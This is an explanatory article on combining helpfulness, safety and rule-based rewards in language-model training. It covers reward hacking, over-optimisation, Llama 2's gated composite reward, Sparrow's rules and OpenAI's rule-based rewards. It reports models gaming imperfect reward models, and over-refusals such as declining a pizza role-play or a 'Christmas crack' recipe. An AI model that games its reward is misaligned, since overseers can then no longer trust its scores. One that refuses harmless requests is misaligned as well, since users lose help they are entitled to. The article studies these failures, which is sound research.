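# Combining helpfulness, safety and rule-based rewards in one training run

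## What was proposed in 2016, and what does it mean to combine unlike rewards?

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a number called a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that scored well. For a language model, an attempt is a response to a prompt. Developers usually want the response to help the person who asked, avoid helping anyone do harm, and follow the developer's written rules. One way to train for all three is to score each response separately on each goal, combine these scores (the components) into a single number (the composite reward), and train on that number.

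A model can score high on any reward in a way its designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) suggested that a combination of several rewards might be harder to hack than a single one. They described the idea in four sentences and did not test it with an experiment. Whether it covers today's mixtures of helpfulness, safety and rule-based rewards depends on what kind of combination they had in mind.

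### From comparisons to a reward

People can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write a formula for a helpful one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a training method on such comparisons, at first for simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the clip they preferred. A neural network learned from these choices to predict a reward, and the agent trained on that prediction. The gap between two clips' predicted rewards gives the probability that a person prefers one to the other, just as the gap between two Elo ratings in chess gives the probability that one player beats the other.

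Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. It has three steps. Contractors first write good answers to sample prompts, and a pretrained language model learns to imitate them. Contractors then rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking yields many pairwise comparisons (nine responses make 36 pairs). These comparisons train the reward model, a language model altered to output one number instead of text. If $y_w$ is the response the contractor preferred for prompt $x$, and $y_l$ the one passed over, training minimises

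$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores correspond to an even chance of either being preferred; a lead of 1 corresponds to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. Only differences matter here, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, which becomes a nuisance for anyone who later wants to compare the scores of two different reward models.

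The third step trains the policy, which is the language model viewed as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts probability towards responses that scored better than expected. No person reads the responses at this stage, so the policy learns what people want only through the reward model. The labels used to train that model are noisy; Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

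Ouyang and colleagues also ran into a problem that later made separate rewards attractive, which is that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user asks for something harmful. They put helpfulness first when they collected training comparisons, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished model. With a single score, someone has to settle such conflicts before training starts.

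The policy's reward normally includes a deduction as well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used it early on to keep the policy from moving too far from the starting model, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives the full reward as

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

with $\pi$ for the policy, $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $\beta$ for the weight of the deduction. If training has made some response ten times as probable as it was at the start, the deduction for that response is $2.3\beta$. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response, and it keeps the responses close to those the reward model saw in its own training. How much it matters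 in practice is less clear. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a weight of 0.001 with divergences typically below 100, so that the average deduction stayed below 0.1, and concedes that the term "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

### Why a higher score stops meaning a better answer

The reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, fitted to limited data. Over-optimisation means training past the point where a higher score still means better behaviour. The summarisation team observed this by training policies against one reward model to different degrees and asking labellers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

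Human labels are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then trained policies against the proxies. As training went on, the gold score rose and later fell. It followed $d(a-bd)$ for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and $d(a-b\log d)$ for reinforcement learning. Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The first curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance; the second peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxies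 had smaller values of $b$, so their peaks came later and higher.

Why does the gold score fall, when it might simply level off? Suppose first that the proxy equals true quality plus independent random noise. The responses with the highest scores are then partly good and partly lucky, and true quality rises by only a fraction of the rise in the proxy:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

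With equal variances that fraction is a half, which is still a gain, so well-behaved noise cannot produce a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to a different effect. Training leads the policy to produce responses unlike those in the comparisons, and patterns that held among ordinary responses stop holding. In their example, longer answers were always better in the comparisons, so the reward model extrapolates that longer is always better, and the policy learns to write absurdly long answers. They had seen this happen in other experiments. The summarisation team had measured the length bias directly by having labellers make small edits that improved a summary. When the edit also shortened the summary, their larger reward model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for humans.

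In Gao and colleagues' experiments the KL penalty did not cure any of this. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of the penalty, so that adding one amounted to stopping early (they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings). More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

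$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. They prove this for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, and it fits their experiments closely, in which a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and so raises the ceiling by about 41%. A developer who wants to train harder than that allows has reason to look for a second source of information about quality.

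### The 2016 passage

Amodei and colleagues wrote before any of these language-model results, and their running example is an office-cleaning robot. The robot might close its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or pour bleach down the drain if it is rewarded for using cleaning supplies, which normally tracks how much work it has done. The seventh of their ten tentative defences is "Multiple Rewards", and they write that a combination "may be more difficult to hack and more robust".

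"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives two examples of what the several rewards could be. One is "different physical implementations of the same mathematical function". If two separate devices compute a game score, an agent that corrupts the memory of one has not yet affected the other. The other example is "different proxies for the same informal objective". If the objective is a clean office, the proxies for the cleaning robot might be the mess a camera detects and the amount of supplies used. Pouring bleach down the drain raises the second measure but does not improve the first. The paper suggests combining the rewards by averaging, taking the minimum, taking quantiles, "or something else entirely". It adds that some bad behaviours may still affect all the reward functions "in a correlated manner". Dirt swept under a rug, for example, is hidden from both the camera and the people who work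 in the room.

The passage's only citation, number 41 in the bibliography, is to Kalyanmoy Deb's chapter "Multi-objective optimization" in the 2014 volume *Search Methodologies*. The chapter is a general introduction to problems with several conflicting objectives, which makes it a slightly odd fit, because the rewards in the two examples are attempts to measure one thing.

### Cross-checking and division of labour

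Combining several rewards can mean cross-checking or a division of labour. In cross-checking, every reward measures the same quantity, and the designer hopes they won't all be wrong in the same cases. In a division of labour, each reward measures something different, and the designer wants them together to cover everything that matters.

The difference is clearest when the rewards disagree. Under cross-checking, a disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong. Christiano and Amodei, who worked on the 2016 paper, used this idea a year later in the study with the video clips. They and their colleagues trained several reward predictors on random resamples of the same human choices and averaged the normalised outputs. They also sent people the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most, treating disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, although choosing pairs this way did harm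 in some tasks. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) later tested such groups of reward models on language.

A clear, accurate set of instructions for making a poison would score high for helpfulness and low for safety, and both scores would be right. They differ because the two goals conflict, not because of measurement error, so somebody has to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other. Meta's Llama 2 is an example of this case, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

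The 2016 text describes combining rewards as a way to cross-check measures of one objective. Both of its examples refer to "the same" function or objective, and its suggestion of quantiles only makes sense for repeated measurements of one quantity (the median of a helpfulness score and a safety score has no clear meaning). A safety score is not meant to measure good behaviour as a whole, since a refusal to name the capital of France should get full marks for safety. Helpfulness and safety are therefore not two proxies for the same informal objective of "good behaviour in an assistant". Amodei and colleagues do discuss adding an unlike term to a reward in their section on side effects, where they combine the task reward with a penalty for changing the environment. They offer the penalty as protection for the things the task reward leaves out, and do not claim that it makes the task reward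 harder to game.

So training on helpfulness plus safety extends the 2016 proposal. The extension may well be sensible, but the argument for redundancy does not automatically apply to it.

### How many bad responses get through

Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of the bad responses it is supposed to catch, and either check alone can reject a response, as when the composite reward is the minimum of the two.

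If two checks test for the same faults and each misses 10% of bad responses, a bad response gets through only when both miss it. When their errors are independent, this happens $0.1\times0.1=1\%$ of the time. When their errors coincide completely, the second check adds nothing and 10% get through. For errors with correlation $\rho$, the joint miss rate is $0.01+0.09\rho$, so a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%. Reward models trained on the same comparisons normally have correlated errors. For example, if longer answers won in the data, both models will overrate length.

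When each reward checks for a different fault, it hardly matters whether their errors are independent. If 100 bad responses include 50 unhelpful ones and 50 unsafe ones, and each check misses 5 of its 50, then 10 get through, because no second check covers the same fault. That is 10%, the same as for two perfectly correlated checks on a single fault. Without the safety check, all 50 unsafe responses and 5 unhelpful ones would have got through. The second reward catches a new kind of fault but doesn't reduce the misses on the kind already checked.

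All these figures assume that bad responses arrive at random, but training searches for high scores, and a bad response that the checks miss may have a very high one. Suppose one in ten of the starting model's responses is bad and, pessimistically, that the missed ones outscore every good response. With independent cross-checks, one response in 1,000 is bad and missed; with fully correlated cross-checks, one in 100 is. Best-of-100 sampling then picks a missed response about 10% of the time in the independent case and 63% in the correlated one. At best-of-1,000, the independent case also reaches 63%. Gao and colleagues ran their experiments up to best-of-60,000, where picking a missed response would be almost certain in either case. Their formula for the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which gives 3.6 at 100 samples and 5.9 at 1,000. On these assumptions, cutting the miss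 rate tenfold lets the policy move about 2.3 units further before it reaches the same risk.

Reinforcement learning exploits scoring errors more than sampling does, because each bad response that wrongly scores well becomes more probable the next time. When separate rewards score helpfulness and safety, the policy has less to find. The instructions for the poison are correctly given a high helpfulness score, so the policy only has to find a wording that is wrongly scored as safe.

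## Why did Llama 2 train separate reward models for helpfulness and safety?

Llama 2 is a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. Its chat versions, Llama 2-Chat, are the best-documented early case of training on different kinds of reward. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two goals sometimes conflict and a single model may not score both well. A single model would have to pick the better response and also tell adversarial prompts from harmless ones, because a refusal is a good answer only to the adversarial ones.

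### Two sets of comparisons

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model, chose one, and rated how much better it was on a four-step scale. They followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, so nobody had to weigh one goal against the other. For safety, they wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behaviour and chose the safer response. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons over 14 weekly batches.

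The safety annotators also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the pairs, the preferred response was safe and the other was not. Both responses were safe in 47% and unsafe in 35%. Meta left out pairs where the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer the safer response.

Meta trained both reward models with the pairwise loss that Ouyang and colleagues used, but required the preferred response to outscore the other by a set margin, which was larger when annotators had rated the preferred response "significantly better". The safety model's loss had an extra term based on the safe and unsafe labels, which raised the share of unsafe responses scoring below 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 73.0% to 90.4%. This term tied the otherwise arbitrary scale to actual safety, which Meta needed because it later used a fixed cut-off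 for "unsafe".

Each reward model trained partly on the other's kind of data. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of data drawn from Meta's safety comparisons and open-source datasets. The safety model used all of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's public harmlessness comparisons, with helpfulness data making up 10% of the mix. That 10% helped most on pairs in which both responses were safe, where the preference had to depend on something other than safety. Because the two models shared some training data and both started from pretrained chat models, their errors were probably not independent.

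On held-out safety pairs, the safety model agreed with the annotators 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. On held-out helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model reached 63.2% and the safety model 56.2%. Guessing would give 50%. Agreement is low mainly because the two responses in most pairs are similar in quality. The safety model agreed with the annotators 94.3% of the time when one response was safe and the other unsafe, but only 56.9% of the time when both were safe and 59.9% when both were unsafe.

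The helpfulness and safety reward models each did best on their own test set, which is weak evidence for Touvron and colleagues' conclusion that training two separate models makes reward modeling easier.

The helpfulness model scored within 1.7 points of the safety model on safety pairs. Its training data included safety comparisons, so it is the closest thing in the paper to a joint model. The paper reports no reward model trained in full on both goals, so the gain from using separate models is unknown.

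### Two goals inside one reward model

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, ran the missing comparison on much smaller models. They trained three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2 in three ways: on helpfulness comparisons alone, harmlessness comparisons alone, and both. With three random seeds, that made 54 reward models. They then measured how often each kind scored the right response higher on public benchmarks, including XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution.

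| The right response is | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| to refuse a dangerous request | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| to refuse (XSTest) | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| to answer (XSTest) | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |

The mixed models often scored well below the better specialist, and the drop from 96% to 42% on dangerous requests is serious. But the specialists' high scores are easy to get, because a model that nearly always prefers the refusal will score very well wherever refusing is right. Averaged over the two XSTest rows, the mixed models reach 75%, while the specialists reach 52% and 51%. Touvron and colleagues worried that a mixed model would struggle to tell adversarial prompts from safe ones, but on this test only the mixed models could do so to any useful degree.

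The same caution applies to Tanwar and Atanasova's measure of behavioural retention. When at least one specialist got an item right, the mixed models also got it right 57% of the time on helpfulness tasks and 62% of the time on harmlessness tasks. Two specialists with opposite habits will together get nearly every item right, so no single model could be expected to match them.

Their evidence from inside the networks is stronger. For each specialist, they listed the 10% of its neurons with the highest average activation on its own kind of data. The two lists overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons. Setting the shared neurons to zero in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks, while removing neurons that appeared on only one list lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

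Next they replaced the shared neurons' activations in the mixed model with those from each specialist in turn, and recorded whether the two replacements moved accuracy in the same direction (+1) or in opposite directions (−1). On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, barely different from the 0.09 for random neurons. So the two goals seem to compete for the same neurons, at least in judgements about safety.

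The mixed models' scores were also closer to zero, with smaller gaps between good and bad responses even when the models ranked them correctly. A policy trained on these scores would probably get a weaker signal, but Tanwar and Atanasova did not train one.

Learning several objectives together can also help. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports that training a single preference score alongside scores for several objectives improved both. The single score became more resistant to reward hacking on unfamiliar responses, and the multi-objective scores became accurate enough for a 7-billion-parameter model to beat a 70-billion-parameter baseline. Helpfulness and harmlessness may be unusually hard to combine, because they can require opposite responses to the same prompt.

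### From two scores to one reward

Having two reward models left Meta with the problem of turning their scores into one number. Let $R_s$ be the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, both between 0 and 1. The composite reward starts from

$$R_c(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged or } R_s(x,y)<0.15\\[2pt] R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

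On prompts that Meta had tagged as liable to draw an unsafe response, only the safety score counts. On all other prompts, the helpfulness score counts unless the safety score is below 0.15, in which case the safety score replaces it. The rule uses one score at a time and never trades one off against the other.

Three more steps produce the reward that the policy trains on:

$$R(x,y)=\operatorname{whiten}\big(\operatorname{logit}R_c(x,y)\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

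The logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, undoes the logistic function and spreads out scores near 0 and 1. Whitening then shifts and rescales the results, normally to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, to keep them in proportion to the KL penalty. Meta set the penalty's weight, $\beta$, to 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

Suppose a response to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.95. If its safety score is 0.10, the gate selects the safety score, and the reward before whitening is $\operatorname{logit}(0.10)=-2.2$. If a slight rewording raises the safety score to 0.16, the gate selects the helpfulness score instead, and the reward becomes $\operatorname{logit}(0.95)=2.9$. The reward therefore rises by 5.1 when the safety score crosses the gate's threshold, but raising the safety score further, even to 0.99, doesn't increase it.

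The next table adds two responses whose scores appear in the Llama 2 paper. One explains how the organisers of a Ponzi scheme set it up. The other replies to a user who asks the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invites her out for a slice. The model declines because the topic is not "appropriate". The paper does not give the tags for these prompts, so the table shows the reward before whitening with and without a tag.

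| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward if untagged | Reward if tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, below the line | 0.10 | 0.95 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Worked example, above the line | 0.16 | 0.95 | 2.9 | −1.7 |
| How to set up a Ponzi scheme | 0.21 | 0.98 | 3.9 | −1.3 |
| Declining to talk about pizza | 0.70 | 0.04 | −3.2 | 0.8 |

The tag can greatly change a response's reward. The safety model gave the Ponzi explanation a low score, but without a tag, that score is just high enough that the gate doesn't use it, and the response gets the highest reward in the table.

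The pizza refusal is an over-refusal, meaning it declines a request that is safe to answer. If the prompt is untagged, the refusal earns −3.2, less than the −2.2 for a response that the gate flagged as unsafe. The rule puts the two models' scores on one scale, although nothing in their training makes a helpfulness score of 0.04 worse than a safety score of 0.10. This strongly discourages over-refusal on untagged prompts, while on tagged prompts the only pressure against it comes from whatever the safety model learned about unhelpful answers.

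### What the 0.15 threshold lets through

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (precision), and 55% of the unsafe responses scored below it (recall). If recall were the same for untagged prompts, 45% of the unsafe responses to them would score above the threshold and receive their full helpfulness score.

That is an inference from a test set and could be wrong in either direction. The test prompts were written to provoke unsafe behaviour, so unsafe responses to them may be easier or harder to spot than unsafe responses to ordinary prompts. The policy also changes during training, which makes an unsafe response more likely if it passes the gate with a high helpfulness score. The share that gets through could well grow as a result.

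Most of the misses on the test set come from the threshold rather than the safety model. With a cut-off of 0.5, recall was 90.4%. If both recall figures describe the same model, about 35 of every 100 unsafe responses scored between 0.15 and 0.5. The safety model rated these as more likely unsafe than safe, but the gate would miss them on an untagged prompt.

But a higher threshold could have switched off the helpfulness score for harmless answers. One harmless answer to the pizza prompt had a safety score of 0.44, and a harmless (though inaccurate) description of a dessert called "sex in a pan" had 0.47, so a threshold of 0.5 would have done this to both.

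### More safety data, more refusals

Touvron and colleagues tested how safety data affects helpfulness by fine-tuning six versions of the model. All six used the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus a different share, from 0% to 100%, of about 100,000 safety examples. As the share of safety data grew, the mean safety score rose markedly and the most unsafe responses gradually disappeared, while the mean helpfulness score stayed about the same. Meta's own two reward models supplied these scores, so any fault the models shared would not show up in the results. The experiment also did not compare different rules for combining rewards.

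Average helpfulness stayed stable as the team added safety data, but the model mistakenly refused a small group of prompts more often. The team trained a classifier to detect refusals and counted the mistaken ones. On the ordinary helpfulness test set, these rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or one case to eight. On 210 prompts chosen because they sound dangerous but are harmless, the rate rose from 15% to 27%. One of the trained models refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, and explained that crack is an illegal drug. When asked for jokes for a comedy roast, the model trained with 1% of the safety data gave an insulting joke, which scored 0.05 for safety and 0.65 for helpfulness. The model trained with all of the safety data declined, scoring 0.93 for safety and 0.38 for helpfulness.

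Such conflicts also appear across the whole safety test set. When Touvron and colleagues plotted the two scores against each other, some safe responses had high safety and low helpfulness scores, and some unsafe responses had the reverse. These unsafe responses are the greater concern for the gate, because on an untagged prompt they need a safety score of only 0.15 to receive a high reward.

Some evidence of improvement does not rely on the reward models. Over several rounds of testing and refinement, the number of prompts expert testers found that provoked a violation from the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. But Meta changed many things between those rounds, and the combined reward was only one part of the process.

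### Was it the combination or the retraining?

Touvron and colleagues looked for signs that the policy had learned to exploit the reward models. They compared the reward models' scores with human ratings on a seven-point scale and found them well calibrated overall. They also scored the policy with a more general reward model trained on open-source data, in case their own scores kept rising while quality did not. They had "not yet observed any such divergence", and suggested that repeated updates of the models might be helping to prevent it.

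Each week, Meta collected new comparisons using its latest chat models and retrained the reward models on them. This addresses the cause of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues emphasised, which is that the policy moves away from the responses the reward model learned from. Until the fourth of five versions, Meta trained only by rejection sampling, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and learns from the highest-scoring one. Meta then added reinforcement learning, which ran for 200 to 400 iterations with early stopping, and the paper gives the piecewise rule for this later stage.

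*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied repeated retraining with a single objective and no safety score. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a gold model replaced human annotators. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and the reward models 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote new responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model compared them, and a new reward model and policy were trained.

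In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, as long as each round's policy started from the original model. The gains flattened after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after four. Policies that started from an over-optimised policy had trouble recovering.

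The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarting the policy every time. Meta's procedure was close to this, since its final helpfulness reward model used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and each new version of the policy started again from the base model. Wolf and colleagues also tried averaging the reward models from successive rounds. With the smaller reward models, this gave no significant gain over using the latest one alone. With the larger ones, averaging or taking the minimum did nearly as well as pooling all the comparisons.

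These experiments used small models and simulated labels, and Llama 2 may have behaved differently. But retraining on fresh comparisons removed most of the over-optimisation without a second objective, so the apparent absence of over-optimisation in Llama 2 isn't evidence that combining helpfulness with safety prevented it. Separating the two explanations would require training a policy on one joint reward model with the same weekly retraining, which the paper doesn't report.

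## How are written rules turned into a reward and added to a learned one?

Meta's safety annotators worked from written guidelines, but the Llama 2 reward models learned mostly from which response the annotators preferred. A guideline that seldom decided a comparison would barely affect the reward models' scores. Developers can give such guidelines more influence by having a model check responses against each rule separately and adding the results to the learned reward.

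### From human labels to a prompted grader

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) used human labels to train a dialogue agent called Sparrow to follow 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". Raters took one rule at a time, tried to get the agent to break it, and recorded whether it had. The researchers then trained a reward model on these labels. It takes a conversation and the text of a rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule. Because the rule is part of the input, one model can score all 23.

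Sparrow's reward was the sum of the average rule score, the score from a separate model of human preferences, and small program-checked rewards for valid and concise replies. The two learned scores have different ranges, so the team normalised each with a running mean and standard deviation before adding them. Training on preferences alone made rule-breaking more common, and adding the rule score reduced it. In the final tests, raters who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

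Some rules showed no such improvement, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules. They also suspect that many of the preference raters, who had never done the rule task, picked responses without noticing that they broke a rule. If so, the preference score would have rewarded some of the same responses that the rule score penalised.

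OpenAI replaced the human labels with a grader, a language model prompted to judge whether a response meets a stated criterion. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 itself sorted responses into four kinds: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style, disallowed content, or a safe answer. OpenAI rewarded the model being trained for refusing prompts known to request harmful content and for answering prompts known to be safe. It also computed weights for this extra reward so that the reward would outweigh unwanted preferences in the learned reward model.

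### Propositions, features and classes

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) explains one way to build a reward from written rules and set its weights. OpenAI had already been using rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*.

Developers first decide how the model should respond to each kind of request. Mu and colleagues covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and allowed three types of response. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for people who may be at risk of self-harm, declines with more sympathy and encourages them to seek help. The third type, an answer, is for all other requests, including borderline ones such as classifying a hateful text.

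Mu and colleagues then broke the desired behaviour down into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user's request" and "contains disallowed content". They found that language models judge such narrow statements more accurately than they rate a response against a long set of instructions. The same proposition can count for or against a response, depending on the request. For example, encouraging the user to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal but undesirable in a hard one.

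For each proposition, the grader takes a prompt with instructions and a few examples and outputs "yes" or "no". The reward uses the probability of a "yes" as a feature, written $\phi_i$, so a doubtful case gets a value such as 0.6.

Five more features give the probability that the response belongs to each of five classes: ideal, acceptable but with style flaws, unacceptable, illogical, and disallowed. Mu and colleagues compute these probabilities by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions that define each class, then rescaling the results to add up to one. In total, a hard refusal has 20 features, a soft refusal 23 and an answer 18.

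The grader was a model trained only to be helpful, which labelled disallowed content more precisely. The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand and adjusted the grader's prompts until its answers matched their labels. Their largest grader reached an average accuracy of 93.6%. It did best on threatening language (99.6%) and worst on whether a response fully answers the request (82.9%).

### Fitting the weights to the total

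The total reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is a sum:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y)=R_{\text{rm}}(x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

$R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and the weights $w_i$ determine how much each feature adds or subtracts. To find the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these might be one perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgemental tone, and one response with the disallowed content. The rules already determine how these rank, so nobody had to compare them by hand. For every pair in which $y_a$ ranks above $y_b$, the loss is

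$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b)-R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

This hinge loss is zero when the better response's total reward is at least 1 higher than the worse one's. Because the loss compares total rewards, the weights have to compensate for the learned reward model's errors.

Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb. Response A politely refuses and has a learned score of 0.5, while response B gives instructions and has a learned score of 2.0. For simplicity, this example uses only two features, the probabilities of the ideal and disallowed classes. They are 0.90 and 0.05 for A, and 0.05 and 0.90 for B.

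| Weights (ideal, disallowed) | Total for A | Total for B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.59, −0.59 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1.00, −1.00 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| 1.47, −1.47 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Fitting the rule part on its own would stop at the second row, where the refusal leads by 1 on the rules but the bomb instructions still have the higher total. Fitting the total continues to the last row, where larger weights would no longer reduce the loss. OpenAI considers this an advantage because the rules are only as strong as they need to be, so the learned reward can still influence things like writing style.

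The same property limits the safety margin. With the weights in the last row, a version of response B with the same features and a learned score above 3.0 would get a higher total reward than the refusal. The features are probabilities, so the rules can subtract only a limited amount, while the learned score has no fixed ceiling. The fitted weights are not guaranteed to work on responses that the reward model overrates by more than it overrated any synthetic response, and Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that long training tends to find such responses.

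Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few of them, and about 300 prompts per response type are enough. Developers can check the total reward on held-out examples before they train a policy on it. With the largest grader, a worse response scored higher than the ideal one in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for answers.

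### Safer than helpfulness alone, with few over-refusals

Mu and colleagues compared three policies of roughly GPT-4's size. The first used only helpfulness data. The second also used safety comparisons from experienced annotators, who rated four responses per prompt from 1 to 7. A single reward model covered both goals, an approach Meta had avoided. The third used the helpfulness reward model plus the rules.

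For the human evaluation, researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them. By their count, 283 of the prompts should be answered and 70 should get a hard refusal. A separate automated test used 790 prompts that OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged as unsafe, taken from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

| Trained on | Not unsafe (human) | Not over-refusing (human) | F1 (human) | Not unsafe (WildChat) |
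|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% | 69.3% |
| Plus human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% | 99.8% |
| Plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 96.0% |

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two human percentages, is a poor guide here. It is higher for the helpfulness-only model than for the one trained on human safety data, even though the helpfulness-only model gave unsafe responses to 31% of the WildChat prompts.

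The human safety figures look mild because they seem to include responses to harmless requests. The percentages match 309, 330 and 321 safe responses out of 330, and could not come from the 70 hard-refusal prompts alone. If every unsafe response came from those 70 prompts, the helpfulness-only model failed on about 30% of them and the rule-trained model on about 13%.

The gap between the models is larger on WildChat, where the rule-trained policy gave unsafe responses about 4% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the policy trained on human safety data. But a model can score well on this test by refusing too much, because a refusal counts as safe even when the model should answer. At least 85 of the flagged WildChat prompts in the human evaluation were requests the model should answer.

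So training with the rules led to somewhat less safety but far fewer over-refusals. It had little effect on general ability, with scores on four standard benchmarks staying within about 1.5 points of the helpfulness-only model's.

### What happens when parts of the reward change

For their ablations, Mu and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and trained policies with about 0.5% of the large model's compute. In the appendix that lists the results, the headings for safety and over-refusal appear to be swapped in most rows. As printed, the policy trained on human safety data would be the least safe and would hardly ever over-refuse, which contradicts the paper's text. The table below corrects the headings. "Ideal style" is the share of hard refusals with no faults.

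| Reward | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | Ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Joint reward model with human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| Helpfulness plus rules, fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Helpfulness plus rules, fixed weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Helpfulness plus rules, fixed weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Rules alone on safety-related prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |
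| Joint reward model plus rules | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% |

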